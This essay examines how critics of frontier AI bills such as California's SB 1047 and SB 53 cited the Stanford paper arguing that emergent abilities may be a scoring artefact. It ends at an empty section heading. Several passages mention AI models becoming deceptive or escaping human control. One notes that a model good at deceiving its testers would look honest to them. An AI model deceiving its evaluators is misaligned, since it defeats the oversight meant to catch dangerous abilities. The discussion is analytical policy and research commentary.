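# How opponents of frontier AI legislation used the finding that emergent abilities may be a mirage

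## The bills, the compute thresholds and the worry about unexpected abilities

In April 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, three computer scientists at Stanford University, published the paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* An emergent ability is one that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that many of the reported cases result from how researchers score the answers. The paper won an outstanding paper award that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

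The finding entered political debate because governments were then drafting rules for the most capable AI systems, and one argument for acting early was that dangerous abilities might appear without warning. Some opponents of the rules cited the research to argue that abilities grow predictably, so lawmakers can wait for evidence. Others concluded from it that nobody can tell from a model's size what it will be able to do, so laws that sort models by size use the wrong measure. Judging either argument requires knowing what the rules say and how much they depend on the worry about unexpected abilities.

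### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is trained on a very broad range of text and other data, and people can use the same model for anything from translation to programming. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, defines the term more narrowly as a highly capable model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the safeguards the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such an ability.

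A definition based on a model's abilities is hard to put into a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law covers a model before it starts building one, when there is nothing to test. Lawmakers therefore turned to training compute, which a company can calculate in advance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's numerical parameters during training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

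American rules repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, about 320 times the roughly 3.1 × 10^23 used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would need eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that perhaps no developer had yet used that much, and estimated that the compute alone would cost around $100 million or more.

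They gave several reasons for using a compute threshold. It is simple and objective, and a developer can tell from the plan for a training run whether the run will cross it. Because compute is expensive, any developer that crosses the threshold can probably also pay for compliance. The substantive reason is that models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities, and so are more likely to have dangerous ones. They also conceded that better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. They did not make a definite recommendation.

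Legislators turned to compute because they had no rigorous way to tell, before training, whether a planned model would be dangerous. The case for thresholds therefore assumes that compute predicts ability well enough for a threshold to be useful, but not well enough for regulators to forecast which models will be dangerous and regulate those. Critics could dispute either assumption.

### The rules and what became of them

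President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into US federal policy. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its abilities, as a large, broadly trained model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Until the Secretary of Commerce settled the technical conditions, companies had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave harmfully. The order did not require companies to get a licence or prevent them from releasing a model.

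President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models", but the order expands voluntary oversight and avoids formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

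California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went furthest. The version that both houses passed (*Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if that further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to build in the means to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

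The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the 10^26 threshold each year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because, according to the trade association CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), he found it too broad and not properly based on risk.

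State bills then moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed the first of these bills, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state and respect whistleblower protections. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It has been in force since January 2026.

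New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors began with a test close to SB 1047's, 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, but the final version moved closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes all three state laws as aimed at models that bring in more than $500 million a year. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires an independent audit of each large developer's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.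 The first of these annual audits is due in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, also uses the 10^26 threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would also bar states from imposing some of the duties just described, but according to a summary that one of its sponsors issued in November, more protective state laws would stand. Utah's HB 286, which had the same compute threshold, died in the state senate this year after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

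### The argument from surprise

Supporters of these rules argued, among other things, that dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. The mirage paper bears on this argument, which people were making publicly before any of the bills. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The mirage paper came out about five weeks later.

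The research behind the phrase was *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). A language model learns by predicting the next word, and its error falls so regularly with scale that researchers can fit a curve to it across more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper surveyed tasks on which performance did not improve this regularly. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. LaMDA, a Google model, jumped on the same test at about 10^23.

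Their most telling case is a benchmark called Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's makers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault, and suggested building a different sort of model. That was a reasonable conclusion from the results they had, but it was wrong. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with about eight times the compute, and it could do the task.

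Anderljung and colleagues based the policy argument on results like these and called it the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem".

1. Developers can forecast how far a larger model's error in predicting the next word will fall, but the forecast does not tell them which tasks the model will be able to do.
2. On some tasks models perform at chance until they reach a certain scale and then perform far better, so tests on smaller models give no warning.
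3. Abilities that could do severe harm may arrive in the same way.
4. After a developer has released a model openly, or a thief has copied it, nobody can reliably withdraw what it can do.

Therefore the law should place duties on models above a certain scale before anyone has shown that they are dangerous.

Wei and colleagues supply the evidence for the first two steps, but the third is an extrapolation. Their survey covers abilities such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and Anderljung and colleagues said that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous abilities. The survey also does not support any particular compute threshold. Wei and colleagues stressed that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it, and every jump they listed happened well below 10^26.

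The white paper also describes ways a model could surprise its developer even if its abilities had all grown smoothly with scale. Users find new ways to get more out of a model after its release, as when they discovered that asking it to reason step by step improves its answers. Customers can fine-tune it on their own data, or connect it to a search engine or a calculator. The range of things a general-purpose model might do is also too large for anyone to test in full.

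The second step is the one open to challenge, as Wei and colleagues had recognized. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match might "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six of their tasks they also checked a finer measure, the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and found that it improved in small models whose ordinary scores were still flat. They did not think this explained everything, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and the finer measure did not let them predict the scale at which the ordinary score would start to rise sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took the suspicion much further.

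The sudden jumps in ability may be artefacts of scoring, with smaller models improving all along under a score too coarse to show it. If so, that would seem to matter more for SB 1047, whose duties began before training, than for SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report. Yet even SB 53's findings refer to a government able to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

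## What the 2023 paper showed

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way models were scored could explain two features of the jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues had collected. The jumps were sharp, meaning that a family of models went from no ability to clear ability almost at once, and unpredictable, meaning that nobody could foresee the model size at which they would occur.

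Schaeffer and his co-authors dispute only the claim that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably as models get larger. They could be right about that even if a large model does something useful that a small one cannot.

### From tokens to whole answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

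Averaged over a large body of text, this is the error that falls so regularly with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that it follows a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters in the model, c is a positive constant, and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N rises. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability p that the model gets a token right:

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

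As a model gets larger, its chance p of getting each token right climbs smoothly towards 1. An all-or-nothing metric gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so the model must get all L tokens of a correct answer right. If its chance of getting each token right does not depend on the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring come apart like this:

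| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Expected number right out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.9 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model gets two more tokens right on average, but the all-or-nothing score barely changes. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the model again gets two more tokens right on average, and the score rises from 3 percent to 35 percent. Someone who saw only the all-or-nothing scores would think the model had learned almost nothing in the first step and a great deal in the second.

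Suppose the loss halves each time the number of parameters increases tenfold. A model with p = 0.5 scores 0.1 percent on the ten-token task, and successive models, each ten times larger, score 3, 18, 42 and 65 percent. If the answer has twenty tokens instead, a model must be ten times larger to reach each of these scores. So the size at which a model seems to acquire an ability depends partly on how long the answers are.

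The example also shows that the formula produces a late rise but not necessarily an abrupt one, because how steep the curve looks depends on how fast the loss falls. Slides from a Stanford seminar, the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), illustrate a very discontinuous curve with an exponent of 10, compared with about 0.3 in the halving example. With an exponent of 10, doubling the number of parameters would cut the loss about a thousandfold.

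Two other factors can make a gradual rise look more sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a test with few questions cannot register a small success rate. A model with a 0.5 chance of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times in ten and appear unable to do the task. Researchers also often have only a few large models to test. If none of them falls in the range where the score climbs, the chart goes straight from low to high.

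The formula does not cover the jumps on multiple-choice questions, which Wei and colleagues had raised as a difficulty. Schaeffer and his co-authors reply that the usual multiple-choice score is itself a step, because a model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 if it does not. With two options, a model's score stays at 0 as its probability on the correct one rises from 0.30 to 0.49, then jumps to 1 when that probability reaches 0.51. A continuous metric, which changes gradually as answers improve, would register both improvements. One example is the Brier score, which with two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, so lower is better. It falls from 0.49 to 0.26 with the first improvement and from 0.26 to 0.24 with the second.

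This reply is less complete than the p^L argument. A test's overall score jumps only if a language model's probabilities on many questions cross one half at about the same model size. The simple model treats every question alike, so it assumes they do.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges its other simplifications. It treats the tokens in an answer as independent, though a footnote concedes they are not, and it gives every token the same chance of error. If a model that gets one digit right is likely to get the rest right too, the all-or-nothing score will be higher than p^L and will rise earlier. The paper justifies the approximation on the ground that it produces curves with the same general shape as the published ones. It also makes a more basic assumption, that p rises smoothly on the task in question. The scaling laws it cites describe the loss over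 a whole body of test data, and that average can fall smoothly while the loss on one kind of question drops suddenly. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues' first experiment used the best-known examples of emergence. They tested the four models of the GPT-3 family that OpenAI offered to the public at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After showing each model two solved examples, they asked it to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers.

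When answers of four or five digits were scored by exact match, the model family reproduced the published pattern. Accuracy was near zero for the smaller models and then jumped for the larger ones. The paper then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make an answer correct. If each digit is a token and the correct sum is 7,559, an answer of 7,569 is one edit away and an answer of 1,234 is four edits away. Both score zero under exact match. Under edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size.

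The experiment's strongest feature is that both scorings used the same answers, so the difference can only come from the score. Its weakness is that it tested only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Four points are enough to show that a curve has no obvious jump under a finer score, but not to show much about its shape between the two largest models.

Researchers also disagree about which score matters. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 survey, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people want an exact answer for many tasks, such as when they ask ChatGPT for 15 + 23. An answer that is one digit out is of little use to them.

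That objection does not apply to the second result, which came from keeping exact match as the metric and adding many more test questions. On the larger test, every model in the family, including the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks. Scores also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as p^L implies. So some of the reported zeros had been small positive numbers that earlier tests were too short to detect. Still, a model that gets a few sums right in a thousand is useless as a calculator, so in practice the ability does appear only in larger models.

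### Surveying BIG-Bench

To test whether arithmetic was a special case, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, with published results for several model families. The test assumed that emergence would appear under any sensible metric if it were a property of a model family and a task, but would cluster under a few harsh metrics if it resulted from scoring.

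The 2023 paper first applied an "emergence score" devised by the makers of BIG-Bench. The score is the difference between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical step between one model and the next larger one. If five models of increasing size score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.54, the total rise is 0.53 and the typical step is 0.01, so the emergence score is 53. A family that climbed from 0.01 to 0.54 in four equal steps would score 4.

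By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used Wei's hand-compiled list. On that list, claimed emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92 percent of them appeared under either exact string match or the multiple-choice score.

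The 92 percent figure alone does not show that the metrics caused the jumps. If most tasks in a benchmark use those two metrics, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. The paper responds that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other scores did not show the jumps. It also reports a direct test on LaMDA, whose answers were available through BIG-Bench. On the tasks where LaMDA showed emergence under the multiple-choice score, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

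The paper surveys metrics broadly across BIG-Bench but rescores only part of it. Wei's list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, attributes 67 cases to BIG-Bench tasks, of which 42 belong to PaLM, 17 to GPT-3 and only 8 to LaMDA. Google had not made PaLM publicly available, so Schaeffer and his co-authors could not collect its answers and rescore them. Another 51 cases on the list are school and professional exam subjects on which Chinchilla, a private DeepMind model, did well. Schaeffer's team did not rescore PaLM's success on Word in Context either. For most of the recorded cases, then, the claim that scoring explains the jump is an inference from the metric and from the cases they could check.

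The paper also argues that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are so many combinations that a few will probably show a jump by chance. It puts the total at about a million, although its figures multiply to 88,000. The problem remains with the smaller total, because picking the most dramatic charts from tens of thousands doesn't correct for how many there were to choose from.

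### Creating jumps in vision models

The last experiment tried to create an apparent jump instead of removing one. As far as the authors knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in image models as the models got larger. If harsh scoring is enough to cause an apparent jump, it should be possible to produce one in them.

The researchers trained a series of small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, each with more capacity than the last. The average error fell smoothly as capacity grew. They then scored each network by the share of pictures it rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share stayed near zero until the networks reached a certain size, then rose rapidly. The chart resembled a published case of emergence in language models.

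Two more experiments used the logic of p^L. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size. An apparent jump appeared when the scoring gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. The same pattern appeared in an older type of image network that classified handwritten digits.

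In an April 2024 AIhub interview titled *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Miranda described the two halves of the paper as tests in opposite directions. Switching from a harsh score to a soft one made the jump disappear in language models, and switching from soft to harsh created a jump in vision models. He compared the second half, on vision models, to an experiment that changes one variable and observes the result.

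The vision experiments in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" show that a harsh score is enough to produce an apparent jump in ability. They do not show that harsh scoring caused any particular jump in a language model. Testing that requires rescoring the model's own answers, and the paper reports doing this for GPT-3 and LaMDA.

Miranda also defended partial credit on its merits. He said that teachers do not decide a pupil cannot do arithmetic because the pupil forgot to carry a one, and that exams often award marks for each part of a solution. He advised people to know which metric matters for their purpose, and not to be surprised by sharp jumps if only an exact answer earns credit. He complained that some work in the field is overhyped and overclaimed, and hoped that readers would become more sceptical of reported results.

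### Scope and caveats

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" limits its thesis to a particular task, a particular model family, and fixed model outputs. Fixed outputs means that the paper applies different scoring methods to the same answers. Changing the scoring method changes how a researcher describes a model but not what the model can do. The paper compares models only by size.

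Schaeffer and colleagues showed that abilities were "predictable" only in a limited sense. They found that finer scores form smooth curves across existing models, and they correctly predicted how scores would respond to a change of metric, a larger test or a longer answer. They did not use small models' results to forecast a larger model's score. Later researchers tried that, with mixed success.

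The paper's practical advice is therefore that researchers who want to forecast how models will improve should probably use a continuous metric, or else collect enough test questions to measure very small success rates. These methods make surprise less likely, but the paper gives no reason to think that a jump will be less surprising to people who keep using coarse scores on short tests.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" warns at the start of its limitations section that it should not be read as claiming that language models cannot display emergent abilities. Its message is that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages induced by researcher ...". The authors also noted that they could not query several of the models involved. They conceded that the best metric may depend on human preferences, which might have thresholds, and they knew of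 no studies on whether people judge a model's answers in that way.

Schaeffer and his co-authors left room for other explanations. Ethan Caballero and colleagues had suggested that the power law governing a model's improvement can break, so that some abilities really do arrive abruptly. Eric Michaud and colleagues had suggested that models learn many small separate skills, and that a task becomes possible once a model has learned all the skills it requires. Schaeffer and his co-authors called the second idea very interesting, and wrote that the first idea and their own account could both be true, each for different abilities. The ReFORM Reading Group objected that many of the abilities people care about may not depend smoothly on the probability of each token.

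Several matters that are central to the debate about frontier rules lie outside the paper altogether:

- Schaeffer and his co-authors did not test dangerous capabilities. They mention them in the introduction as a reason why emergence matters to AI safety, and then measure arithmetic, BIG-Bench tasks and image recognition.
- They did not study post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. They compared models of different sizes, not one model before and after such training.
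- They did not let the models use tools. The models answered from the prompt alone, without a search engine, a calculator or the ability to run programs.
- They did not measure speed in calendar time. Their charts show how scores change with the number of parameters, and how quickly companies build larger models is a separate question.
- They did not discuss law. They evaluate no bill or compute threshold and make no recommendation to governments.

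### Faithful, extended and overstated use

The paper contains nothing about politics, so people who cite it in political arguments nearly always have to go beyond it. That is legitimate, but it matters whether the audience can tell which part of the argument comes from the research.

A use of the research is faithful if it claims only what the research shows, extended if the speaker adds a premise and marks it as their own, and overstated if the speaker credits the research with something it does not show. The sentences below are invented examples of these grades, based on the two opposite conclusions that critics of frontier rules have drawn.

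| Grade | To argue that abilities are predictable | To argue that abilities are not predictable from size |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Some jumps in test scores vanish when researchers score the same answers more finely." | "The size at which a model seems to gain an ability depends partly on how researchers score it." |
| Extended | "Some jumps vanish under finer scores. I expect dangerous abilities to grow gradually too, so we can wait." | "The size at which an ability seems to appear depends on the score. To my mind that makes compute a poor trigger for legal duties." |
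| Overstated | "Stanford researchers have shown that AI models do not gain abilities unexpectedly." | "Stanford researchers have shown that a model's size does not tell you what it can do." |

The overstated sentence on the right is further from the paper than the one on the left. Schaeffer and his co-authors base their whole argument on the assumption that performance improves smoothly as models grow, so in their model size does help predict performance. The size at which the improvement starts to show depends on the score used. The sentence on the left is broadly in line with the findings, but it drops the word "some" and turns a result about scoring into one about models in general.

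The grades measure how accurately a speaker represents the paper, not whether the speaker's conclusion is true. Someone can overstate the paper and still be right for other reasons, or cite it accurately in support of a bad law or a bad objection to one. Supporters of frontier rules can misuse the paper just as easily, for example by citing its caveat as evidence that dangerous abilities will emerge.

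*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, describes the finding accurately. It says the paper gives evidence that there "may be a sense in which" emergent abilities are a mirage, in that a different metric can turn an abrupt jump into a smooth improvement. A legislator who wrote that the paper "suggests that fears of sudden dangerous abilities are unfounded" would also be hedging, but about danger, which the paper did not examine.

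According to a summary on Schaeffer's website, *Are Emergent Abilities of Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) implies that smooth scaling laws "may underlie seemingly unpredictable capabilities", which stays close to the results. Schaeffer claimed more than his experiments had shown when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable models.

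## The argument that abilities grow gradually and dangers will be seen in time

According to this argument, if a model's abilities improve smoothly as it gets larger, a dangerous ability should appear in a weak form first. Testers will notice it and have time to act, so legislators can wait for evidence of danger before they impose duties. The mirage paper supports only the premise that abilities improve smoothly, and only for the tasks it covers. Whether anyone will be testing for a dangerous ability, and how long they will have to act once they find it, are separate questions, which the paper's authors were answering in public within a fortnight.

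### From the preprint to the press

Schaeffer and colleagues had meant to keep the preprint quiet for a couple of weeks, but word got out and they announced it early. They still framed it as a question of whether the researcher's choices might better explain emergent abilities.

On 8 May 2023, ten days after the preprint appeared, Stanford HAI published an article about it titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, dropping the question mark from the preprint's title. The article contrasted the finding with the pause letter, which more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed by then. Schaeffer told the article's writer, Katharine Miller, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The line beneath the headline was stronger, presenting it as a finding that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts".

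The last part of the article is headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Miller wrote that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto it. Schaeffer granted that AGI could still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

The mirage paper makes no such forecast. It does not mention AGI, and its smooth curves show the performance of models that already existed on tasks whose answers the testers already knew. To see AGI coming, somebody would have to choose the right tests before the ability arrived and then read the trend correctly. Schaeffer hedged slightly by saying "should", but Miller presents the prediction as what the research means for the future, and her readers could not have told that it isn't in the paper.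 The claim about AGI is overstated, partly by one of the paper's own authors.

Miller also reported that 25 of 29 metrics (86 percent) showed no emergence. The NeurIPS version of the paper finds possible jumps under 4 or 5 of 39 metrics, which leaves a similar share, 87 to 90 percent, without them. The authors may have added metrics after May, since they did revise their wording. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* quotes the preprint as saying that earlier claims of emergence "might likely be a mirage", whereas the NeurIPS version says that *some* of them appear to be mirages.

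Miller also made a less obvious mistake, which matters more to anyone hoping for advance warning, by writing that the other 25 metrics reveal "a continuous, linear growth in model abilities". In the paper, "linear" describes a kind of metric, and a low emergence score means only that no step stands out from the rest. A family of models that scored 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 percent as the models got larger would also get a low emergence score without improving overall, so a low score does not guarantee a gradual rise that somebody could watch.

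The authors went further in an email to Vice, which covered the preprint within days. They described a common fear that the next, larger model "might (unpredictably) become toxic or deceptive or malicious", and linked it to the worry that AI will slip out of human control. They wrote that they had instead found "no giant leap of capability". This was an overstated answer to that fear, because their experiments had not tested for deception or malice. Vice published the statement under the headline *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers*.

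A baseball example in the same email is a better guide to what the result allows. If you rank players by their average hitting distance, the scores spread out smoothly. If you ask only whether a player's average exceeds 325 feet, most players score 0 and a few score 1. A scout needs the distances to pick out the players who are close to 325 feet. Smooth improvement in AI abilities similarly gives warning to people who have the finer measurements.

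Two outlets kept the qualifications. The Decoder wrote that the finding could be good news for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It added that the paper had not ruled out emergence or examined in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reported that abilities develop gradually "depending on how you measure them", and included objections alongside the paper's argument.

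Koyejo told Quanta that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replied that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, said that some abilities still jump under continuous metrics. WIRED reprinted the story with a new headline, *Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*.

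Li objects that even if everyone accepts that a model's accuracy on single tokens will keep rising smoothly, no one can predict from this the size at which a model will first complete a dangerous task from start to finish, which is what a legislator would want to know.

### Andrew Ng's letter

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, was among the best-known opponents of SB 1047. His main objection, quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, was that the bill made the mistake of "regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". In September 2024 he centered a letter to his readers on the mirage paper. The letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, opened issue 266 of The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI.

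That issue, The Batch's *Nations Sign Binding AI Treaty, Waymo Reveals Safety Record*, also reported on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature on 5 September. California's legislature had to pass its bills by 31 August, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill*. Ng's letter therefore reached readers while the governor was deciding. Ng does not name SB 1047 or any other bill in it, so anyone who uses the letter to oppose a particular law is going beyond what he wrote there.

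His argument runs as follows.

1. A model's error rate on single tokens falls slowly as the model grows, and apparent jumps in ability might come from scores that turn this slow decline into something like a step.
2. Suppose a score requires ten correct digits, as a combination lock does. The chance of getting all ten appears to jump even if the chance of getting each one rises gradually.
3. Progress in AI has been gradual before. GPT-3 followed BERT, GPT and GPT-2, and the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after many years of improvement in computer Go.
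4. A person's ability to do mathematics, to reason or to deceive grows gradually, and so will AI's.
5. The ability of AI to be used in harmful applications will therefore grow gradually too.

Therefore, as long as people keep red-teaming and monitoring AI systems, "we will have plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

Ng summarises the research accurately. He writes that emergent properties "might be" an artefact of the metric, and his example of a ten-digit lock applies the paper's formula to an answer ten tokens long. For the lock to open half the time, the chance of getting each digit right has to reach about 93 percent, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. Somebody who counts correct digits will have had warning long before then, because the average will have been climbing.

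The same example causes trouble for the claim that harmful uses will grow gradually. A thief with nine correct digits out of ten still can't open the lock. Likewise, an attack that needs ten things to go right fails if only nine do, so a fairly small further gain in skill can turn nearly useless help to an attacker into real help. Applied to a harm with many steps, the paper's reasoning implies that successful attacks will rise late, even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. Ng can still claim that something people could watch improves gradually, but his argument depends on somebody watching it.

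Ng's historical examples suggest that specialists would notice a danger before the public did. He says that "many of us" saw GPT-3 as a promising step long before ChatGPT appeared, and that AlphaGo's victory took the public by surprise. In both cases, specialists who had followed the intermediate results were less surprised than everyone else. Legislators are mostly in the position of the public, so the examples support letting more people see intermediate results at least as much as they support leaving developers alone.

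His argument about deception relies on an analogy. During a game of hide-and-seek, his five-year-old daughter told her three-year-old brother to say that she was in the bathroom when she was in the closet, but she whispered so loudly that Ng heard everything. Bad liars do give themselves away, and if AI systems lie badly for a long time, people will have a long time to notice.

But the mirage paper's method needs a correct answer against which to give partial credit, as in arithmetic. Nobody has an equally clear measure of how close a model is to deceiving people well. Tests for deception also become less reliable as the ability grows, because a model that successfully deceives its testers will look honest to them. Ng acknowledges that analogies between human and machine learning can mislead, and he introduces this one with "I think", which properly marks his extension of the research as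 his own view.

Ng's premises do not include a rate of growth, so they do not show that there will be "plenty of time." Ability could rise smoothly with model size while companies build larger models so quickly that the whole rise takes a few months. Ng also offers no evidence here about particular dangers, which is needed to judge whether the warnings so far have come early enough.

### Ng's condition and what SB 1047 required

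Ng's confidence depends on continued red-teaming and monitoring. SB 1047 would have legally required much of that work for models above its threshold, through its rules on testing, outside audits and incident reports. Someone who accepted all of Ng's letter could have supported those parts of the bill to make sure that the red-teaming and monitoring continued.

Ng could also oppose the bill without contradicting himself, since it carried penalties and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and many developers were already running safety tests without any law. But his letter supports a vote against the testing duties only if one also assumes that developers will keep testing when it is expensive or when a competitor is about to release first. The mirage paper has no bearing on that assumption, and Ng does not argue for it in the letter.

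The paper does bear on what sort of testing would meet Ng's condition. A red team that records only whether an attack succeeded is using an all-or-nothing metric, and will keep recording failures while the model gets steadily closer to success. To get the early warning that Ng expects, testers would have to record how far each attempt got, or run enough attempts to detect a success rate of one in a thousand. Ng explains the metrics clearly when he discusses arithmetic, but does not apply the same reasoning to red-teaming.

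### The footnote in Lofgren and Eshoo's letter

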